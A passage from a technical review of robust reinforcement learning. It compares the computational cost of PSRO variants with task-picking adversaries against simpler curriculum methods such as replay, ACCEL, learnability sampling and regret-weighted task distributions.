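For comparison, when reweighting 20 fixed tasks, about 150 rounds are enough to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the return range. At 7 million training steps per policy, those rounds would take 1.05 billion steps, even without evaluators.

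Evaluators account for three quarters of the training in the FARR example, and some of them may be unnecessary. If a policy already in the pool reaches FARR's threshold on a new task, the task is feasible and needs no evaluator. This shortcut doesn't work for regret, which depends on the exact value of the best return.

Shorter training runs would also save steps, but shortening the evaluators' training is riskier than shortening the learner's, because an undertrained evaluator can remove a solvable task from training.

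A better search for tasks could be worth the extra computation. Running the learner's mixture for 100 episodes on each of the 121 settings in the HalfCheetah test grid would take about 2.4 million steps, less than a tenth of a round's training, and could find weaknesses that three random tasks would miss. But the settings with the lowest returns may well be infeasible, and checking each one takes up to 7 million more steps.

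Finding out for certain which tasks are feasible takes even more computation. For their final test, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies at each of the 121 settings. At 7 million steps per policy, that comes to about 5.9 billion steps, ten times as many as in the 20-round training run.

### Hours and hardware

Each of the MuJoCo experiments by Lanier and colleagues took roughly 72 hours on a computer with 128 logical processor cores, four RTX 3090 graphics cards and 512 gigabytes of memory. A single training run used five cores, and most experiments didn't use the graphics cards because the networks were small. The learner's policy and the three evaluators can train at the same time on 20 cores, so a round doesn't have to take much longer than training one policy. Lanier and colleagues added three tasks per round instead of one to take advantage of this parallel training.

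Running time isn't proportional to the number of training steps. In Lava World, each policy trained for at most 150,000 steps, about one forty-seventh of the HalfCheetah figure, but the experiments still took 8 to 24 hours. The number of rounds may have differed, and simulation and logging take up a large share of the time when networks are this small.

Liang and colleagues trained GRAD, their PSRO method for resisting step-by-step disturbances, on V100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. Each training run used a single V100 and took about 20 hours for each of the Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah robots and about 40 hours for each of the more complex Ant and Humanoid. They trained each version with ten random seeds, so one version of GRAD on all five robots needed about 1,400 hours of processor time. Because training took so long, they first tuned the training settings on a much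 simpler problem, balancing an inverted pendulum.

The GRAD paper reports no training times for the methods it compared GRAD with, but it gives some step counts. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on the other two. The ATLA baselines, which train a robot and an adversary in alternation without pools, trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on the difficulty of the environment. GRAD therefore trained for about two to five times as many steps, and some of its advantage over these baselines could come from the extra training. Extra computation may also explain part of ASRO's lead over its baseline, which shrank when both had the same running time.

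### Which savings apply to task-picking adversaries?

Since training dominates the cost, the most useful savings either make each policy cheaper to train or spread the training over more machines. Researchers have tested several approaches, mostly in games where both players train policies:

| Approach | What it reduces | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Training several policies at once | Waiting time | Random matrix games, Leduc poker, Barrage Stratego |
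| One network for all policies | Repeated learning of basic skills | Rock-paper-scissors and a grid-world version of it, simulated football |
| Shared experience | Episodes needed for training | Kuhn and Leduc poker, simulated chasing and pushing games |
| Starting from an earlier policy | Training steps per policy | Ant robot with a task-picking adversary, games between trained players |

### Training several policies at once

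PSRO is hard to run in parallel because each round depends on the results of the one before. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, get around this by starting later policies early. They arrange the policies still in training in a queue:

1. The policy at the front trains against the equilibrium mixture of the finished policies.
2. Each policy behind it trains against the equilibrium mixture of the finished policies and all the unfinished ones ahead of it.
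3. When the policy at the front stops improving, it joins the finished policies and never changes again.
4. The next policy moves to the front, and a new one joins the back.

The policies further back train against the ones ahead of them, which are still changing, but they learn basic skills that will be useful later. Every policy finishes its training at the front, against a fixed mixture, so the method keeps the convergence guarantee of ordinary PSRO.

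In Leduc poker with three parallel workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all three workers trained against the same mixture. The simpler method was only slightly faster than PSRO without parallel training. Pipeline PSRO's three workers therefore took roughly half as long as one worker, but used about 50% more computation. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) similarly points out that Pipeline PSRO doesn't learn more per unit of computation, since each policy still has to learn the basic skills for itself.

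Running PSRO in parallel can also make it fail. An earlier version by Lanctot and colleagues keeps training every policy, even those that have stopped improving. Small changes in the early policies then disturb all the later ones, and in tests by McAleer and colleagues this version never reached a low exploitability in Leduc poker. In another method, Rectified PSRO, each policy trains only against opponents that it already beats or draws with. McAleer and colleagues show how this can fail by adding a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the other three. Rectified PSRO finds rock, paper and scissors but stops before finding the fourth, because each of the three is already a best response to the options it beats or draws with.

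When the adversary picks tasks, the second policy in the queue could train on the task mixture that PSRO would use if the first policy, still in training, were already in the pool. Finding that mixture requires measuring the unfinished policy's returns repeatedly as it improves. In the HalfCheetah example, one set of measurements on 60 tasks takes up to 1.2 million steps, so six sets of that size would take as many steps as training the policy. Using fewer episodes per task would reduce the number of steps but make the mixture less accurate.

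### One network for the whole pool

Every policy for the Ant robot has to learn to walk before it can head for a particular goal. If each new network starts from random weights, PSRO has to repeat the training for walking in every round. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a single network for all the policies. Its inputs are the robot's or player's observations and a list of probabilities that specifies the mixture of opponents to respond to. The probabilities enter only in the last few layers, so the policies share most of the network. Training on any one mixture can therefore improve the skills that all the policies use.

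All the policies train at the same time, so the designer doesn't have to decide when each one is finished. That decision is hard because a policy that has stopped improving may only be stuck for a while. A second network learns to predict the payoffs, which avoids measuring every pair of policies separately, but 30 per cent of episodes still go towards estimating them.

Liu and colleagues compared NeuPL with ordinary PSRO in a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player collects items while seeing only a small area in front of it, and the players then compare their collections. NeuPL's pool of eight policies beat PSRO pools of the same size, even when PSRO had made twice as many network updates. All the experiments in this game finished within two days, using 128 processes to run the game and one TPU chip to train the network.

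This result suggests that sharing can save at least half the training, but Liu and colleagues only compared the pools with each other. A pool can win that comparison and still be easy for a new opponent to exploit. A separate test gives more direct evidence of sharing. New players that started with the trained network's perception and memory layers learned to beat strong mixtures of opponents, while those that started from random weights failed despite long training.

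When policies share a network, an update that helps one can make another worse. The payoffs of old policies also keep changing, so they have to be estimated again. The convergence proof assumes exact best responses. It also covers only symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same policies, and a game between a robot and the weather isn't symmetric. For such a game, the learner could use a shared network that takes the task probabilities as an extra input, while the adversary keeps an ordinary list of tasks.

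Simplex-NeuPL, a later version, may be more useful if the designer doesn't know which task mixture the robot will face. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it occasionally trains on randomly chosen mixtures instead of those from the meta-solver, in order to produce a single network that can respond well to any mixture of opponents.

### Sharing experience between the players

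When both players train policies, ordinary PSRO collects separate episodes for each of them. Bighashdel and colleagues instead collect one set of episodes, in which the players' current mixtures play each other, and train both best responses on it. In their Leduc poker test, PSRO used 10,000 training episodes per player in each of 100 rounds, or 2 million in total, while the shared version used 1 million.

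The simplest form of this method stopped improving much earlier than PSRO did. The recordings show only what the current policies do, so they contain little information about how a very different policy would perform. Of the remedies Bighashdel and colleagues tried, the best was to let the policies in training choose about half of the actions during data collection, which brought exploitability close to PSRO's with half the training episodes. Training the players separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap, but raised the total to about 1.1 million episodes by the same count.

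The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the policies in training choose a share $\delta$ of the actions, payoffs span a range $R$, and each response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, then a player can gain at most $\varepsilon+2R\delta$ by switching policy. The best results came from $\delta=0.5$, which makes this bound $\varepsilon+R$. That guarantees nothing, because no player can gain more than $R$ anyway.

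FARR would gain little from this method because its adversary picks tasks at random and has no training to share. The saving could be larger when the adversary's oracle also uses reinforcement learning, as in the patrol planner MIRROR. Data could also be shared between tasks that differ only in their rewards. For example, a recording of the Ant robot walking to one goal can be rescored using another goal's rewards, so the same episode could help train several evaluators. But if friction or wind varies, the same actions lead to different movements, and recordings from one task can be misleading in another.

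### Starting from an earlier policy

The easiest way to reduce computation is to copy the weights of an earlier policy and continue training. According to *Fusion-PSRO* (2024), this is the default in the PSRO code of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. *Fusion-PSRO* merges several earlier policies into one starting network. In its tests, policies that started from the merged network reached a higher average reward than those with other starting points, in about half as many episodes.

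A faster start doesn't always produce a better pool. Yang and colleagues found that when an adversary picked the tasks, continued training helped on the Ant's speed tasks but hurt on its position tasks. They compared only final returns, so their results don't show how much training a warm start would save. In the grid-world game of Liu and colleagues, NeuPL could exploit PSRO pools equally easily whether new policies started from the previous one or from random weights. Copying the last policy's weights therefore didn't bring the same benefits as training one shared network.

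Warm starts could save more computation if evaluators used them too, each starting from whichever policy in the pool does best on the new task. If this cut an evaluator's training from 7 million steps to 2 million, a FARR round would need 13 million training steps instead of 28 million. But the starting policy can also hinder learning. In Lava World, an evaluator that starts from a policy that always jumps into the lava may never find a goal on the platform, and FARR would then misclassify a feasible task as infeasible.

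### Using several policies after training

After training, the user needs to keep only the policies that have a positive probability in the final mixture. Small robot controllers take up little storage. The HalfCheetah networks have roughly 10,000 weights each, so 20 of them would take up less than a megabyte. Twenty networks with a billion weights each, however, would take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a shared network like NeuPL's, the user avoids this by storing one network and a short list of probabilities for each policy.

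Drawing one policy at the start of an episode takes almost no computation. The robot then runs a single network, so each action takes the same computation as if training had produced only one policy. The route planners of Wang and colleagues combine the outputs of several networks at every step, which multiplies the computation per action by the number of networks.

Adapting the policies to a new task can be more demanding, especially if the practice is on a real robot. GiRL adapts every policy in its mixture, but for a single episode the robot could draw its policy first and adapt only that one. With a mixture of five, this gives the same expected return with a fifth of the practice. But if the robot draws again for each episode, it will eventually have to adapt all five.

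## Do simpler ways of choosing tasks do as well?

PSRO trains a new policy in every round and keeps the old ones. A cheaper approach is to train one policy in a single continuous run and change its tasks as it learns. Methods of this kind differ in how they find tasks and in what they remember:

| Method | How it finds tasks | What it keeps | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous training | A second network learns to propose them | Only the latest networks | The policy is robust if training reaches an equilibrium |
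| Replay | Random search, then repeated practice on high-regret tasks | A store of tasks | The same |
| Mutation | Small changes to stored tasks | A store of tasks | The same |
| Learnability sampling | Random search for tasks the learner sometimes solves | A store that it regularly replaces | No guarantee of robustness |
| Task weighting | Gradient steps on the probabilities of listed tasks | The list and its probabilities | Training reaches a local equilibrium |
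| PSRO | A separate search in each round | Pools of policies and tasks | Training reaches an equilibrium if both pools can hold only finitely many strategies and the oracles are exact |

A single policy can in principle do as well as a mixture of policies, because a network with memory that can also randomize its actions can reproduce any mixture. But it is hard to get a single training run to find such a policy and stay there.

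### Training both players at once

In simultaneous training, one network, the adversary, proposes tasks while another, the learner, learns to solve them. After each batch of episodes, training adjusts the learner's weights to increase its returns, and the adversary's weights to decrease those returns or increase the learner's regret. PAIRED works this way, with a third network, the antagonist. Each update overwrites the previous versions of the networks.

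Without old versions to go back to, training can cycle, as in the wind example, where the robot kept switching between braces. A single policy that chose its brace at random at the start of each episode could escape the cycle, but training tends to pull it away from an even mix, because always bracing for one side earns more reward whenever the adversary favours wind from that side.

Lanier and colleagues compared PSRO with self-play in Lava World, the grid world with a hidden goal, which poses the same kind of problem. In self-play, the learner, the adversary and the policy that estimates the best achievable return all train together. Under both the FARR and the regret objectives, self-play cycled and its average return on the worst feasible goal never rose above −9, while PSRO settled on a better mixture. When the adversary was rewarded only for lowering the learner's return, both methods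 produced a learner that jumps into the lava, so PSRO did not make up for a bad objective.

This is the most direct evidence that the pools help against an adversary that picks tasks, but it comes from one very small environment. Lanier and colleagues also trained PSRO with an algorithm that produces deterministic policies, and used a different one for self-play so that self-play's single policy could randomize. They add that self-play may be competitive in other settings.

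### Alternating training and GRAD

Alternating training, in which the two players take turns to learn, also keeps only the latest networks. Liang and colleagues compared it with GRAD, their version of PSRO, on five simulated robots. In one test, a newly trained attacker altered the robot's observations at every step, but could not move far from the average of its last ten alterations. The average returns were:

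| | Alternating training | GRAD | GRAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2D | 2,137 | 3,134 | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,439 | 21% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,617 | 35% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,736 | 74% |

GRAD outperformed WocaR-PPO, a method that prepares for the worst case without training an adversary, by a smaller margin of 5 to 36 per cent.

These results are only indirect evidence about choosing tasks, because GRAD's adversary acts throughout the episode. GRAD also trained for more steps than the alternating method. It trained against disturbances that change gradually, like those in the test, whereas this version of alternating training faced disturbances that could change abruptly. Another experiment removed this last difference by training both methods against gradual attacks on observations and actions together. GRAD still did at least 10 per cent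 better on every robot, and about 30 per cent better on several.

Liang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to a fixed task, in which they changed one physical property of each of three robots for the whole episode. With a stiffer leg joint, Hopper earned 2,692 with GRAD and 2,359 with the better of two versions of another robust method. Walker2D earned 4,204 with GRAD against 4,129, a difference too small to mean much. HalfCheetah, with a weakened actuator, earned 1,369 against 1,143, but GRAD's policy had earned 6,047 on the normal robot, so neither method worked well. The test did not include alternating training, and it used one chosen change per robot instead of searching for the worst one.

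### Replaying high-regret tasks

Replay does without an adversary network. It generates tasks at random and makes the learner practise repeatedly on those where it seems to have most to gain. In the version developed by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, each episode takes one of two forms:

1. **Search:** generate a random task, run the policy on it without training, and estimate the regret. If the estimate is high enough, add the task to the store.
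2. **Practice:** draw a task from the store, favouring those with high estimated regret and those that the learner hasn't seen for a while. Train on it and update the estimate.

One common estimate of regret is the highest return the learner has ever achieved on the task minus its current expected return. A second network, which most reinforcement learning algorithms train anyway, predicts the expected return. This takes much less compute than training an evaluator for every task, as FARR does, but the estimate is too low if the learner has never done well on the task.

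An earlier version of replay also trained on the random tasks. Jiang and colleagues show why this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a share $p$ of training episodes uses tasks with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, the learner's maximum regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

$$2(1-p)B,$$

where $B$ is the range of possible returns. If half the episodes are random, the bound equals $B$ and guarantees nothing. If none are, the excess is zero. Training on less data therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

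The theorem does not establish whether training will reach an equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the store supplies only tasks with the highest regret, while practical versions usually spread practice according to each task's score or rank. Suppose replay draws each of the robot's two goals in proportion to its regret. Training stops favouring either route only when the near goal is drawn one time in three. This happens when the robot walks to the near goal 80 per cent of the time, with a regret of 1.2 there and 2.4 at the far goal. Walking to the near goal two thirds of the time would give a regret of 2 at both, so replay could settle on a policy with a higher maximum regret than necessary. PSRO's meta-solver avoids this error by computing the equilibrium probabilities from the whole payoff matrix.

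Jiang and colleagues compare the stored tasks to an adversary's past strategies, which makes the store similar to PSRO's pool of tasks. Their method has no matching pool of policies, so the learner can keep an old skill only by continuing to practise it.

Jiang and colleagues trained policies with memory on random mazes for 250 million steps and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Replay outperformed both domain randomization and PAIRED, which trains an adversary, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion steps. The best policy had learned to roughly follow the right-hand wall. That rule solves any maze whose walls are all connected, so this learner had little need for a mixture of policies.

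The second test was a racing game in which the learner steers from images of the track. After 5 million steps of training on random tracks, policies drove on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The version of replay that trained only on stored tracks beat the earlier version, although it learned from half as much data. Its minimum returns also tended to be higher than those of the other methods. PAIRED did badly because its adversary found tracks that suited the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the learner ended up driving poorly even on easy ones. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but the combination still did worse than domain randomization, which has no learned adversary.

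### Mutating stored tasks

Random search becomes inefficient as the learner improves, because few random tasks are then both difficult and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds a step to replay. After the learner practises on a stored task, ACCEL makes a few small changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks in a maze. It then runs the policy on the new version without training and stores that version if its estimated regret is high.

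This works if similar tasks have similar regret, so that a small change to a useful task often produces another useful one. The changes also accumulate. Mazes that began as empty rooms ended up with more walls and longer solutions than mazes found by random search.

As with replay, the policy is guaranteed to have the lowest possible maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the maze policies on much larger mazes, 51 cells wide, with episodes of more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's policies succeeded in 53 per cent of episodes and replay's in 25 per cent, while the other methods failed. In another experiment, a two-legged robot learned to cross terrain that the designers described with five numbers. These are average success rates over ten training runs:

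| | Replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 65% |
| Extremely difficult terrain | 1% | 12% |

The improvement is large, but the walking robot still fails on 88 per cent of the hardest terrain, so it is not robust to an adversary that can choose that terrain. Starting with simple terrain contributed more to the robot's gain than the mutations did. This makes the method harder to use when the designer doesn't know what a simple task looks like.

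Mutation doesn't depend on training a single policy, so PSRO could use it too. In FARR, for example, the adversary could mutate the tasks in its pool instead of adding three random ones per round. COvolve already does something similar when its language model rewrites the current environment.

### Practising what the learner sometimes solves

Replay and mutation both rely on easily computed estimates of regret, which can be badly wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates in a simulator where a wheeled robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. One estimate rose slightly with the robot's success rate, when it should have fallen. The other was so noisy that it often gave priority to tasks the robot had already mastered.

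As a result, the learner spent most of its practice on tasks it could already do. Its average success rate on the stored tasks during training was 84 to 85 per cent with replay and 94 to 97 per cent with ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the network that predicts returns, which predicts poorly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They propose choosing tasks by learnability instead. If the learner solves a task with probability $p$, its learnability is

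$$p(1-p).$$

This is zero if the learner always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. The first factor reflects how often the learner sees a success it can learn from, and the second reflects how much room it has to improve.

Their method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), repeats a simple loop:

1. Generate several thousand random tasks.
2. Run the current policy on each of them several times, without training, and record how often it succeeds.
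3. Store the tasks with the highest learnability, for example the top 100 or 1,000.
4. Train on tasks from the store, sometimes along with new random ones, then return to step 1.

The learner's average success rate was 59 per cent on the tasks that SFL selected. The extra runs in step 2 add little time because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of tasks at once and the policy doesn't learn from these runs. On the navigation problem, a full training run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 minutes with domain randomization and 84 minutes with the version of replay that trains only on stored tasks. The extra runs would take up a larger share of the training time in a slow simulator.

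Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a stricter test than the usual handful of hand-designed mazes. They generate 10,000 random solvable tasks, run the policy ten times on each, and pick the small percentage where it does worst. They then run it again on those tasks, so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't distort the result, and report the new success rate. This measure is the conditional value at risk of the success rate.

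In the navigation problem, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of tasks, but SFL did better on the worst ones. The same happened in mazes, where the methods scored nearly equally on the usual hand-designed tests. Comparing only average success would have missed most of the difference.

The same study suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues replaced learnability with the failure rate and allowed only solvable tasks, which comes close to using true regret. The learner then did as well as with SFL. When impossible tasks were also allowed, the failure rate favoured them and the learner did poorly. This is relevant to PSRO because the evaluators in FARR don't depend on the learner's own predictions, although they need far more computation.

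Much of SFL's benefit comes from leaving out tasks that the learner always or never solves. A version that treated all other tasks equally still beat replay and ACCEL on the navigation problem, though by less than the full method did.

Learnability sampling is not a minimax game, because a task on which the learner always fails scores zero. Suppose the robot in the wind example always braces left, and success means staying on its feet. It always succeeds in left wind and always fails in right wind, so both have zero learnability. If the robot trained only on tasks with high learnability, it would never practise in right wind, even though that is its worst task and easy to handle. PSRO's adversary would choose right wind immediately. SFL works best when tasks vary gradually in difficulty, so that progress on one makes the next partly solvable.

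The formula also requires tasks that end in success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues limit it to deterministic environments. When chance affects the result, a success rate of one half may mean only that the outcome is random. For example, a learner that guesses in Beukman and colleagues' identical T-shaped mazes has the highest possible learnability, even though it has nothing left to learn.

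### Training with a convergence proof

The theorems for replay and mutation describe an equilibrium without showing that training will reach one. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove convergence for a method that trains one policy, by giving the adversary a much simpler job. It has a fixed list of $N$ tasks and controls only their probabilities. If $w$ stands for the policy's weights and $R(\pi_w,\theta)$ for its regret on task $\theta$, the objective is

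$$\min_w\ \max_q\ \left[\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,R(\pi_w,\theta)\;-\;\alpha\sum_\theta q(\theta)\ln q(\theta)\right].$$

The second term, $\alpha$ times the entropy of the task distribution, rewards the adversary for spreading its probability over many tasks. Without further limits, the adversary's best distribution is proportional to $e^{R(\pi_w,\theta)/\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ concentrates it on the worst tasks. The best distribution under a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same form.

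Training repeats two small steps: one moves the policy's weights towards lower regret on tasks drawn from $q$, and the other moves the probabilities in $q$ towards tasks with higher regret. The adversary uses a much larger step size than the learner so that it can keep up as the policy changes. The entropy term makes this possible because it gives the adversary a single best distribution for each policy, and that distribution shifts smoothly as the policy improves. Without the term, a tiny change in the policy could make the adversary jump from one task to another.

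Monette and colleagues show that the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$ as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, so halving it could take up to 16 times as many steps. The tolerance applies to the slope of the learner's objective, not to lost return. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training finds a policy that small changes to the weights can barely improve, even after the adversary adjusts. Such a policy may still be poor. For example, a robot that has learned to crawl may get worse with every small change to its gait, even though walking would work much better. PSRO's guarantee rules this out, but only by assuming that each round finds the best possible response.

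The proof also requires every task and every action to keep some minimum probability, and the networks to be smooth. The score must be regret or negative return, so that the game is zero-sum. The theorem guarantees only that training passes through a suitable policy at some point, not that it ends with one.

The entropy term also introduces error, because it can change the value of the adversary's best choice by up to $\alpha\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of tasks. In the maze experiment with regret as the score, $\alpha$ was 0.032 and $N$ was 4,000, so the limit is about 0.27. If regret ranges from 0 to 1, that is a substantial gap between the objective and the true worst case.

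In their experiments, Monette and colleagues relaxed most of these conditions. They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead of plain gradient steps, and in some environments they kept replacing low-scoring tasks with new ones. They also often used a version of learnability as the score, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The method's biggest improvement was in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varied rules. There they used learnability and set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the entropy term that the proof relies on.

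The maze results are closer to the theory because regret can be computed exactly in the mazes. The regret version clearly outperformed the other methods, including SFL, on the worst solvable mazes, although learnability had seemed the better score in earlier work. This supports using a true minimax objective when good regret values are available. On Craftax, a more complex survival game, the method and SFL performed about equally well when both used the same learnability score, so learning the task probabilities added little.

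Training with the method on XLand-Minigrid took about three and a half hours, compared with nearly three for domain randomization and replay and more than nine for SFL.

### Learners that adapt to each task

Similar shortcuts exist for learners that get some practice on each new task. The model-based method of Lin and colleagues is based on a minimax game over the gap to the optimal return. It alternates between improving its model of the dynamics on the current task and adjusting the task's parameters to widen the gap, without building pools or solving for a mixture of tasks.

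*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* keeps several policies, but unlike those in PSRO, each is trained for a different amount of change in the task distribution. The learner tries them on the new tasks and then chooses between them. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right distance budget in advance, though the trials use up some of the practice.

### The missing comparison

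None of these studies of replay, mutation, learnability or task weighting includes PSRO as a baseline. Parker-Holder and colleagues left comparisons with methods that train populations of policies for future work because of the computation they would require. Lanier and colleagues compared PSRO with self-play but not with replay, and they used PSRO to compare objectives under similar conditions, not to show that it trains quickly. These results therefore don't show which approach gives the better worst-case return for the same amount of computation.

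A fair test would give replay and PSRO the same number of simulation steps. Replay trains only one policy, so that policy could train for far longer than each of PSRO's policies. Both methods would need networks with memory, and a separate search would then look for the feasible task on which each performs worst.

Whether simpler methods do as well probably depends on the tasks. In a maze, one rule such as following the wall can work almost everywhere, so extra training for a single policy may help more than a pool of policies. In Lava World, any fixed route leaves some goal until last, so the learner has to randomize. Replay methods have had most of their success on problems like mazes, while PSRO's clearest advantage over self-play came on problems like Lava World.
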